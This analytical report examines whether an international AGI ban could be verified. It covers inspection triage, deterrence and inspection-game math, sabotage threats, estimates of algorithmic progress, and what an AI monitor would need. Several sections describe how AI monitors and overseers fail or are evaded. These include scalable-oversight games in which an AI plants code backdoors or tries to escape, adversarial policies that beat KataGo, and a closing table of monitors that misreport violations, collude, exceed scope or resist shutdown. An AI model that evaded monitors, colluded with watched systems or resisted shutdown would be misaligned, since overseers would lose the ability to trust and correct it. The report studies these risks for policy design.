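Good monitors can still leave inspectors with a lot of work. All the monitors were poor at finding the point where a split task became harmful. An inspector who learns only that something is wrong in a six-month project may need weeks to find the problem.

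If the inspectorate saved money by having a simple filter read everything and send only the experiments it flags to a capable AI, the AI would never see a new method that the filter missed. Checking a random 1 percent of the unflagged experiments would give the inspectorate only a 1 percent chance of finding any particular missed violation. If the treaty forbids new methods, either the capable AI or a very large number of experts have to read everything. How capable the reviewer has to be therefore depends more on the kind of rule the treaty sets than on the volume of material to review.

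### Choosing whom to inspect

People can make an alarm much more informative by looking where violations are more likely. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* explains that nuclear inspectors looking for secret facilities combine tips from national intelligence agencies with their own analysis to choose suspicious sites to investigate. Suppose a whistleblower's report raises the chance that a particular experiment broke the rules from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. An alarm from the original screening software would then be right about 90 percent of the time.

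Someone has to judge whether the report is credible, which depends on who sent it and what they could have known. Inspectors also have to save their most intrusive powers for the strongest cases. The MIRI treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, while even the two independent screens would produce more than 200 alarms a year, so resident auditors would have to settle most alarms by asking ordinary questions.

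Interviews are useful because an innocent researcher can often explain an odd experiment in a few minutes, and a colleague can confirm the explanation. Lie detectors would be much less useful for screening everyone. In a hypothetical case where 50 of 50,000 researchers were breaking the rules, a test that caught 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others would flag 40 violators and about 5,000 innocent people. Scher notes that scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

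According to Plan A, much better lie detection would make cheating very difficult in later years, because a leader who refused the test would need an excuse. Until then, inspectors would have less help. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that AI would still be fairly weak at enforcement when the agreement has to begin.

Relying more on human judgement doesn't guarantee agreement. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for language models, people rated records of AI behavior on a scale from 0 to 5. Their agreement averaged 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. American and Chinese inspectors, whose governments want different answers, might agree even less.

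### From an alarm to a decision

Inspectors can respond to ambiguous evidence without declaring a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a series of increasingly serious steps. Inspectors would first ask the organization under suspicion for an explanation. They could then interview more of its employees or replay more of its computations. If doubt remained, they could examine material that is normally confidential, such as its code. In an extreme case, they could demand that some or all of the organization's chips stay off during the investigation.

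Governments could also impose a partial penalty for an ambiguous finding. Otherwise an evader might break the rules through many small actions, each with a plausible excuse.

At every step, somebody has to decide that the evidence is serious enough to continue. John Jerome argues in *What Plan A Cannot Verify* (2026) that this is the plan's weakest point. An official has to decide whether some unexplained computing is an accounting error or part of a covert project, and may badly want it to be an error. Jerome points out that in the plan's own list of possible failures, the monitoring works but people ignore the findings. For example, regulators defer to companies, or a leader decides to race ahead and dares others to stop him.

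One reply is that leaders would have good reason to take evidence seriously, because under Plan A a rival could destroy a cheater's computers. Jerome accepts that this discourages deliberate cheating, but thinks it can't stop people from interpreting ambiguous evidence to suit themselves. He proposes a code of conduct that commits leaders to telling the truth, taking responsibility and repairing harm. This is a weak remedy, because leaders who explain away alarms could do the same with breaches of the code.

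If the treaty set triggers in advance, officials would have fewer excuses for not acting. It could require an investigation after a certain number of alarms, or treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation. But automatically penalizing every alarm would be unjust. Even with two independent screens, shutting down a data center after each alarm would punish about ten innocent projects a month. Automatic responses make most sense for early steps that impose little burden, such as a request for an explanation, and for facts that are hard to dispute, such as missing chips.

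Time limits would stop a government from delaying forever, but only if missing one has consequences, as the IAEA's long wait for access in Iran suggests. Under the MIRI treaty, a country has to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. These limits matter more when there is less time to stop a covert project.

Letting each state judge the evidence for itself, as the test-ban treaty does, makes it harder for one government to suppress an alarm. The MIRI treaty would give the United States and China everything its technical body learns, unfiltered. If Chinese officials dismissed an alarm at a Chinese laboratory, American officials could examine the same data and respond. Either country's inspectors could also refuse permission for a medium-sized training run if they had doubts about it. But a challenge inspection needs both countries' consent, so if either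 had doubts, the suspect would not be inspected.

Separate judgements don't help if both governments want to ignore the evidence. A hostile government could also exaggerate a weak alarm to justify an attack. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that rivals would still have to trust the rules for classifying evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project relies partly on total research transparency to limit abuse by the American and Chinese regulators who would ban dangerous lines of research. Outside experts could then challenge a decision, but they couldn't force either government to change it.

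A more intelligent monitor could produce clearer evidence and leave fewer cases in doubt, but a leader could still refuse to act on it. Governments could remove that possibility only by letting the monitor enforce the ban itself, the power Goertzel wanted to give his AI Nanny.

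## Whether the monitor must outthink the evader

Goertzel wanted the Nanny to enforce the ban partly because he expected evaders to become too clever for human inspectors. This is premise 3 of the circularity argument, that outwitting evaders requires strategic ability at least equal to theirs.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The best theoretical support for premise 3 is the law of requisite variety from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The law, which W. Ross Ashby presented in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), is that a regulator trying to keep a system steady needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to block. If an evader can think of a thousand schemes, the monitor needs a thousand countermeasures, and an evader who keeps inventing schemes will eventually get through.

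The online reference page *The Law of Requisite Variety* also allows for buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances without the regulator having to act:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses − buffering.

The subtraction works if variety is in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Suppose an evader has 1,024 schemes (10 bits) and the monitor has 64 responses (6 bits). Without buffering, at least 4 bits of variety remain, or 16 outcomes. The monitor succeeds only if there is one possible outcome, that nobody builds AGI. If physical limits supply 7 bits of buffering, the monitor needs only 3 bits, or eight responses.

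Governments can therefore reduce the evader's options instead of enlarging the monitor. An allowlist does this by making one response, refusal, work against every unlisted program. The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different results. That is often false for a ban on AGI, because switching off an undeclared data center stops whatever training method it was using. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a biological example. A bacterium has only two actions, moving randomly more or less often, but these are usually enough for it to find food and avoid poison in a complicated environment.

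The law also concerns how many responses a monitor has, not how intelligent it is. An inspectorate with a thousand specialists has many responses even if no specialist is as clever as the best evader.

Cleverness still matters because an evader may find a way around the limits, such as a training method that stays under a traffic cap. As with muffled nuclear tests, the people who design the limits have to look for such methods before evaders find them.

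### How likely detection has to be

A treaty can work without catching every attempt if potential violators expect to lose by trying. Suppose that, compared with obeying the rules, a violator gains *G* if nobody detects the violation and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is *p*, the violator can expect on average

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

This is negative, so that cheating doesn't pay, when

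*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

| Gain compared with loss | Chance of detection needed |
| --- | --- |
| *G* is one ninth of *L* | more than 10% |
| *G* equals *L* | more than 50% |
| *G* is 9 times *L* | more than 90% |
| *G* is 99 times *L* | more than 99% |

The required chance approaches certainty as the prize grows. A rogue academic who has little hope of building AGI and could go to prison is near the top of the table. A government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent control of the world is near the bottom, because no ordinary sanction compares to that prize. Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimates of these quantities. A government that thought an unaligned superintelligence would probably kill its citizens might see no gain in building one, and so need no deterrence.

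Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector and somebody who may want to cheat. The handbook chapter *Inspection games* traces the field to arms control problems of the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2020) cites work on nuclear safeguards, infiltration and accounting fraud. The inspector's first aim is to deter violations. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) adds a second aim if deterrence fails, which is to detect the violation as surely and as soon as possible.

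These models give a strong argument against premise 3, because no evader can outguess an inspector who chooses at random. Suppose a company has ten buildings and inspectors visit six of them at random each month. If a visit always exposes forbidden work, the chance of finding work hidden in one building is 60 percent, however intelligent the evader is. That is enough to deter a violator whose gain from cheating undetected equals its loss from being caught. If the gain were nine times the loss, inspectors would have to visit all ten buildings, since nine visits would only make cheating and obeying equally attractive.

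The inspectors can even publish their plan. If the company believes they will keep to it, the announcement can deter cheating, an effect game theorists call inspector leadership. But the guarantee covers only the possibilities in the model. The inspectors won't visit an eleventh building they don't know about, and a clever evader would put its effort into finding one.

Inspectors also have to detect a violation in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models this with a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a similar idea to a pause in AI development by two rival countries. In his main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it secretly breaks out and succeeds, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes development. A country that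 cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, so a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to remove the incentive.

A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. That may be acceptable in ordinary arms control, but not to somebody who thinks one successful breakout would be fatal. Under Gan's assumptions, cutting the chance of success to 5 percent would take about eight times as much monitoring. The most monitoring that both countries would be willing to pay for gives only about a 49 percent chance of detection within the first year. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these percentages are not forecasts. His example does show that enough monitoring to deter a government that weighs the risks correctly can be far too little to stop one that misjudges them.

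### The threat to disable a project

The simple formula applies only if detection ends the violation. A violator might instead carry on after inspectors catch it and still expect to get some share of the prize. If the prize is worth nine times the penalty and that share is more than one ninth, the expected gain from cheating exceeds the penalty, and even a monitor certain to detect the violation would not deter it.

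In Gan's model, the other country responds to cheating by resuming its own development, but this threat may not be credible. In a scenario where racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leading country would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months, once safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous.

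Governments that can disable a project can also deny the prize to a violator whom inspectors catch. This power can lower *G* too, because a government that succeeds in secret may lose its data centers when it starts to use what it has built. If this reduced the prize from nine times the penalty to the same size as the penalty, the necessary chance of detection would fall from 90 to 50 percent. Disabling a project wouldn't work against an AI that had already become powerful enough to protect itself.

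*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this threat already restrains the leading AI powers. It calls the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival racing for superintelligence would start with espionage and could escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centers. Any one rival could do this without a treaty or anyone else's permission.

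Existing human intelligence services, hackers and armed forces would do the work. They would not have to understand a project better than the people running it, because a large data center depends on cooling, power and many staff and suppliers, and is much easier to damage than to build. Building it deep underground would protect it from missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it during that time.

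The three writers would use the threat of attack to persuade rivals to accept inspections, so that nobody bombs a data center that only runs consumer services. Like Scher, they suggest using an AI to read the code on site. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, so it would be a poor substitute for a ban that had to last that long.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the deterrent exists by default, because every government would have to believe that superintelligence is close, that a rival will attack any attempt to build it, and that the attack will either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A superintelligence project is harder to recognize than a bomb program, so leaders would be even more tempted to pretend that nothing was happening.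 thezvi also questions whether sabotage would delay a project by more than a few months, and expects sabotage to become harder as AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors.

These objections are serious, and the first two are political. A smarter monitor would not make a president more willing to bomb a nuclear power. Sabotage also depends on finding the project, which is the monitor's job. As Iran showed, an attack on known sites can end the inspections that would have found the unknown ones. MAIM therefore works better for punishing violations that a treaty inspectorate has found than for replacing the inspectorate.

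### Evaders who use AI

An evader could use AI to plan a covert project, forge its records and look for gaps in the inspections. If premise 3 is right, the monitor would need an AI at least as good as the evader's.

While a ban holds, having to outthink the evader is much less of a problem than it sounds. Nobody has been allowed to train a more capable model, so the evader's AI should be no better than the best lawful one. The inspectorate can use that same model without breaking the ban, and it can run more copies. In the Plan A scenario, the covert Chinese project has 0.25 percent of the world's AI chips. An inspectorate with 1 percent could run four times as many copies of the same model, and its staff could study their own AI to learn the likely behavior and weaknesses of the evader's.

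A monitor and an evader of equal ability can still have unequal chances of success. The evader can choose the time and place and may need to succeed only once, while inspectors have to watch everywhere. But the evader also has to hide many things at once, and one careless purchase or unhappy employee can expose them all. Which matters more probably depends on how many chips and people the project needs.

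The argument fails if the ban comes too late. If companies have already released models that can plan a deception better than any human expert, evaders will have them too. The inspectorate could then match the evaders only by using the kind of AI the ban was meant to prevent. The circularity argument would be largely correct about the monitor's AI, although chip counts and random visits would still work as before.

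It also fails if a covert project has already trained a model well beyond the lawful ones and uses it to stay hidden. The inspectorate can't match that model without training a forbidden one itself. It would have to rely on evidence that the stronger AI can't easily remove, such as a building's power consumption or the testimony of someone who has left the project.

The danger is greatest when both countries pause at the same capability because, as Gan points out, any secret advance then puts the cheater ahead at once. If a slight lead were enough to win, no finite amount of monitoring would deter cheating. If winning required a year's lead, inspectors would at first have a year to find the secret project, but that time would shrink as both countries accumulated chips.

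### Weaker overseers and stronger opponents

Some experiments have measured how an AI overseer does against a more capable AI. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side tried to get past the other. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. They then fitted trend lines and estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability:

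| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Find the liar in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that somebody planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The estimates include help from intermediate models. A trusted model first checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every step has to succeed. Even with this help, oversight usually fails in three of the games. The debate result is hardly better, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

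This is evidence for premise 3 where the monitor can rely only on its own judgement and the evader's AI is much stronger. The monitor does better when the two are equally able. In every game except Backdoor Code, overseers gained more from extra general ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents won only slightly more often than they lost against the weakest overseers. More capable models planted flaws that worked more often, but the working flaws were no better hidden.

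Engels and colleagues conclude that people should choose forms of oversight that favor the overseer from the start and let it gain more from being smarter. A treaty can also set up oversight this way, for example by forbidding any training method that isn't on an approved list.

All four games are simple, and the models were only following instructions to act as opponents. Many of the planted flaws would have been obvious to a human programmer. Real inspectors could also count chips, interview staff and make repeat visits, which the overseers in these games could not do.

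Oversight also has to keep succeeding for as long as the ban lasts. If each year carried an independent 10 percent chance of a permanent failure, the chance of avoiding one would fall below half in the seventh year.

People working with AI may do better than either alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, asked people to do difficult tasks with the help of an unreliable chatbot. The participants did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they had without it. This supports having inspectors use imperfect AI and check what it tells them, though an evader's AI would be trying to mislead them, and deliberate deception is harder to deal with than ordinary mistakes.

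### The Go programs that amateurs learned to beat

A monitor can also be far more capable than the evader and still lose. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an AI opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays Go much better than any human. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although its training took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Human amateurs could beat the opponent, but it beat KataGo by exploiting a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until shortly before it lost.

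People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Searching longer helped KataGo, but the AI opponent still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

Fixing the weakness was hard. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses, including nine rounds of the program and its attacker taking turns to improve. The final program beat nearly all the attacks it had already met. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the program, then won 81 percent of games against it, even though the program was playing well above human level. Go should be one of the easier settings for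 building a robust AI, because the rules are fixed and an attacker can only make legal moves.

These results count against premise 3 and against the idea that a superhuman monitor would solve the problem. They show that a much weaker player can beat a stronger one after enough practice at exploiting its particular weaknesses, so superior general ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for winning. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, warn that an AI overseeing another AI could have similar blind spots, which the other AI might learn to exploit. A Nanny in charge of the whole world would give evaders a single system to study, and it might be confident that all was well until it failed.

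The attackers could practice against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked. An inspectorate could try to deny evaders this large advantage by keeping the details of its AI reviewer secret, changing it regularly and limiting how often anyone may submit the same work. Secrecy would help only partly, because the attackers' AI beat two other superhuman programs in about 6 and 4 percent of games without practicing against them. The best human players would struggle to win 1 percent. If the reviewer were based on a public model, evaders could also practice on that.

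A safer design combines the AI reviewer with checks that would not miss the same things. An evader who had learned to get forbidden code past it would still have to pass a traffic limit, a random visit and an interview with a colleague who knew what the code was for.

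## How long monitoring hardware would be enough

Traffic limits and random visits can stop dangerous training only while it needs a cluster big enough for inspectors to find. That cluster shrinks as better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability and better chips reduce the money, space and electricity needed for that computation. The MIRI treaty limits unmonitored sites to 16 H100-equivalents, so faster chips would not increase the compute allowed, but they would make an illegal cluster easier to buy and hide.

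Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI that needs a city-sized data center to train today might later need only the kind of hardware a university owns. Anybody could then be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, so governments that distrust each other could no longer make a deal that was safe against cheating.

A cap on compute would also not restrict better algorithms, which account for much of AI progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while a 2024 study put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at two- to sixfold. If the two effects multiply, algorithms have supplied roughly 30 to 50 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

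### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues use comes from 2024 work by Anson Ho and co-authors, which covers only pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives a central estimate of about sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

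For the newer estimate, they combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training computation) + *b*,

where *k* is how much capability extra computation buys and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they compared small and large models from the same family of Meta's Llama models, which share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

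e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on *k*, because if extra computation adds little capability, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The estimated yearly factor is four or five using the first two Llama families, but about twenty using Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least computation that any model used to reach each of several levels of capability between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was sixteenfold a year. An average across the levels, weighted by the author's judgement, was about sixtyfold, which means that the requirement halved about every two months. For the following year, the author expected a fall of about twentyfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

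These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 figure leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, including the training that teaches models to reason at length, while the MIRI figures include it. The sixfold estimate is based on the most capable models of each period, while the MIRI analysis is based on the models that used the least training compute to reach a given level of capability, which other models may have reached already. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms, their estimate rose from sixfold to about ninefold.

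There are good reasons to think sixtyfold is too high for planning a ban. Critics of the analysis note that newer models are more likely to have trained for the tests or seen the questions. Reasoning models also do more computation when they answer, so some of the computation apparently saved in training may have moved to that stage. Catching up may also be easier than developing a capability first, because later developers can learn from earlier models. Under a successful ban, there would be no dangerous model to learn from. But even without the highest figures, the plausible rates vary so much that a ban could last a decade or fail within a few years.

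### From 100,000 chips to 100

Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and that the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. The time until it reaches *N* chips is

log(100,000 ÷ *N*) ÷ log *r* years.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Years until 100 chips are enough | Until 16 are enough | Until one is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
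| 6-fold | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 20-fold | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion and 100 would cost about $3 million. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, a project that only a government or a very large company could afford today would be within reach of a small business in a little over six years. If the compute that a dollar buys also doubled every two years, 100 H100-equivalents would cost around $350,000 by then.

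The starting number is an illustration, since nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take. A starting number ten times as high would lengthen the period when monitoring is enough by about two years at the threefold rate and one year at the tenfold rate. An evader willing to train for ten times as long would shorten it by the same amount.

A ban on research would slow the fall in the requirement, perhaps by a lot. If it halved the pace of progress on a logarithmic scale, the requirement would fall by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 3, and 100 chips would become enough after 12.6 years instead of 6.3. If enforcement cut research effort to 10 percent, the upper end of Scher's informal guess, and the pace varied with the square root of effort, it would take about 20 years. The square-root relationship is an assumption, and AI systems that do research could make up for much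 of the missing human effort. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer's sevenfold saving equalled nearly two years of improvement at the threefold rate. Scher and colleagues worry that a jump might give inspectors hardly any warning, whereas a steady decline in the requirement would give them time to lower their limits. Lowering the limits also stops working eventually. If the requirement kept falling, ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

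### The shrinking response window

Even if algorithms stood still, a pause could become harder to enforce because countries would keep adding chips. Gan studies this with a model of two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six months because the follower gets most of its progress by copying:

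follower's monthly progress = its own research + 10.6 percent of the remaining gap.

At first, copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

If both countries agree to pause, the gap between them stays the same, but each country's compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower could do its own research twice as fast after each year of the pause. The later it started cheating, the less time it would need to catch up. This catch-up time is the leader's response window if the leader can restart its own program as soon as it discovers the violation.

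| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Monitoring needed to deter cheating | Worth the cost to both countries? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | One discovery per 31 months of cheating | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | One per 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | One per 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | One per 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | One per 15 months | No |

The third column follows from the chance of catching a cheater in time. If monitoring would uncover a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month, it does so at least once within a window of *w* months with probability

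1 − e^(−*mw*).

The 32 percent chance that deters cheating in Gan's main example requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. If the window halves, inspectors therefore have to be twice as effective.

Each country gains 1.5 units from cooperating and pays 27 units for each monthly discovery that the monitoring would make on average. Neither will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month, or one every 18 months. The shortest workable window is then 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Other inputs move the date a long way:

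| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never worthwhile |

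With monitoring at half price, cooperation is still worthwhile at month 31.8. The model stops there because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 the pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

Cheaper monitoring makes such a large difference because it lets both countries accept a much shorter window of 3.45 months. It could make an agreement possible even between countries with equal compute, where the follower would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause. Money spent on making inspection devices cheap and reliable may therefore gain more time than a larger technological lead would.

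Most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the growth of compute and its effect on research. He writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project, and he fitted the rate of copying to match them. He also assumed that the leader's own cheating would take 12 months to succeed. The dates depend on these assumptions and aren't forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

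The model also treats the leader being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but it might not be one. If the follower cheated from the first day and nobody responded for the whole 36 months, the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because it does research much faster once it restarts. When Gan replaces the risks of catastrophe he assumed with the much higher risk from racing in the AI Futures Project's scenario, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

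The general conclusion is more certain than the dates. As long as countries keep adding chips, the time to respond gets shorter even if nobody's AI improves. A treaty could slow this by limiting chip production. Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic step of dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

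### The possibility that AGI needs little computation

All these calculations start from a system that takes a large cluster to train. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2025 essay "Brain in a box in a basement" that the need for a large cluster may come from current methods and not from AGI itself. He expects AGI to come from a different approach, which researchers could discover by experimenting with toy models and publishing what they find. He thinks that once people know how it works, tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world could probably train a superintelligence from scratch. A critic of Plan A made much the same argument when he called for restrictions on publishing AI research.

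The human brain is some evidence for this view. It runs on about 20 watts, while an H100 can draw 700, and it learns from far less text than a language model does. So efficient general intelligence is physically possible. But we can't infer from this whether researchers will soon find out how to build it, or whether a method that is efficient in brain tissue would also be efficient on chips.

The main reply is that most algorithmic progress so far has depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues traced the largest gains to two changes that help mainly in large training runs, and one participant in the discussion of Plan A put the share of progress that depends on scale at about 90 percent. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that algorithms may have seemed to improve regularly because computing budgets grew regularly. If so, a cap on training runs would itself slow the decline in the worked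 example.

This is good evidence about language models but much weaker evidence about an undiscovered approach. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale, so their estimate assumes that it doesn't. Plan A relies on larger training runs, so a new approach would be discovered in a world with far more computing power than today's, which would make it more dangerous. Another participant in the discussion preferred the opposite plan, in which governments restrict the supply of chips so that algorithms improve more slowly. He guessed that this could often delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

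If Byrnes is right, inspectors can't block an unfamiliar route to AGI by controlling chips, and the circularity argument becomes much stronger. The monitor would have to watch ideas and small machines. It would have to recognize the crucial method among the world's AI papers, private notes and home experiments, as premise 2 claims, and then find everyone using it. Human experts could not read all that, and narrow tools could not detect a method they weren't built to recognize. A general monitor with access to every computer might manage it.

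Even then, governments could take a cruder approach that needs less intelligence, and require every powerful computer, including those in homes, to run only programs on an allowlist. Simple software could enforce this on machines whose owners didn't tamper with them, but it would end most ordinary programming and give governments enormous power over what people do with their computers. Few people would accept such a system to guard against a method that might not exist. It also wouldn't cover old machines that people had kept.

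### Whether monitoring would last long enough

Scher and colleagues judged their design sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They want the halt to last as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, potentially decades. Astral Codex Ten proposes finishing Plan A within a decade or two, and notes that entirely stopping the spread of cheap, capable hardware could take measures that look authoritarian or slow the whole economy.

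The worked example shows how much either plan has to slow research. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 H100-equivalents at the start, and inspectors lose control once 16 are enough, a ban can last ten years only if the requirement falls by less than a factor of 2.4 a year on average. For thirty years, the limit is about 1.3. Every central estimate of recent progress is higher than both limits. The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore have to work very well for a very long time. Plan A needs a smaller slowdown and would try to get it by steering companies toward improvements that are hard to copy or that help only in large runs, such as huge collections of training tasks.

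On the first day of Plan A's scenario, the covert project already has five times as many H100-equivalents as the example requires. Plan A's supporters forecast that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That makes sense only if superintelligence, including all the experiments leading up to it, takes far more computation than one run on 100,000 chips. This may well be true, but a major discovery could reduce the amount needed.

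Barnett doubts anyone will recognize the point of no return in advance, and he recommends acting before the evidence is clear. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse because nobody can make people forget a published method. Even without deciding to halt AI now, governments could require tamper-resistant location trackers on the next generation of AI chips. They could also encourage small customers to rent computing time instead of buying chips, which would keep the hardware in large data centers that inspectors could find later.

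Hardware monitoring can also suddenly stop being enough if somebody trains a dangerous model before the ban or in spite of it. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Training normally leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and Barnett describes it as an unsolved problem to prove to another country that all of them are gone. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to control every small cluster that could run it, even if training a new one still took a data center the size of a town.

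## What alignment and security the monitor needs

As dangerous work comes to need less hardware, inspectors will rely more on AI that reads research, which they must be able to trust. The last three premises of the circularity argument are that this AI would be an AGI (premise 4), that it would be as dangerous as what the ban forbids unless it was aligned (premise 5), and that the main reason for the ban would disappear if people could align it (premise 6). These premises describe the monitor as a single machine, but a real monitor would have many parts, and inspectors would need to trust some far more than others.

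### What each part has to get right

A traffic meter or a register of chips fails by giving a wrong figure, because it is faulty or somebody has tampered with it. Engineers can test the meter against known amounts of traffic, and inspectors can compare the register with the chips on the racks. The meter and the register have no aims of their own, so they don't need to be aligned.

A trained classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories, such as training and inference. It can miss a violation or flag legitimate work. Inspectors can easily measure its accuracy on ordinary cases, but an evader will search for the cases it gets wrong, as the researchers who beat the Go program KataGo did. A classifier that only produces a score can't argue with the inspectors or plan around them.

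A broadly capable language model that reads code and documents could also fail by describing a program as harmless even though it recognizes that the program breaks the rules. The inspectors therefore need it to report honestly and to refuse to collude with the systems it watches, especially as AI writes more of the code. An AI agent that can take actions such as searching a company's computers or switching off chips might also exceed its authority or resist shutdown.

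| Part of the monitor | What failure looks like | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors and ledgers | A false reading or a missing entry | Accuracy and resistance to manipulation |
| Trained classifiers | A missed violation or a false alarm | The same, though resistance to manipulation is much harder to achieve |
| Language models that read research | A violation that the model recognizes and misreports | Also honest reporting and refusal to collude |
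| Agents that act | Damage outside the assigned task, or resistance to shutdown | Also staying within scope and accepting shutdown |

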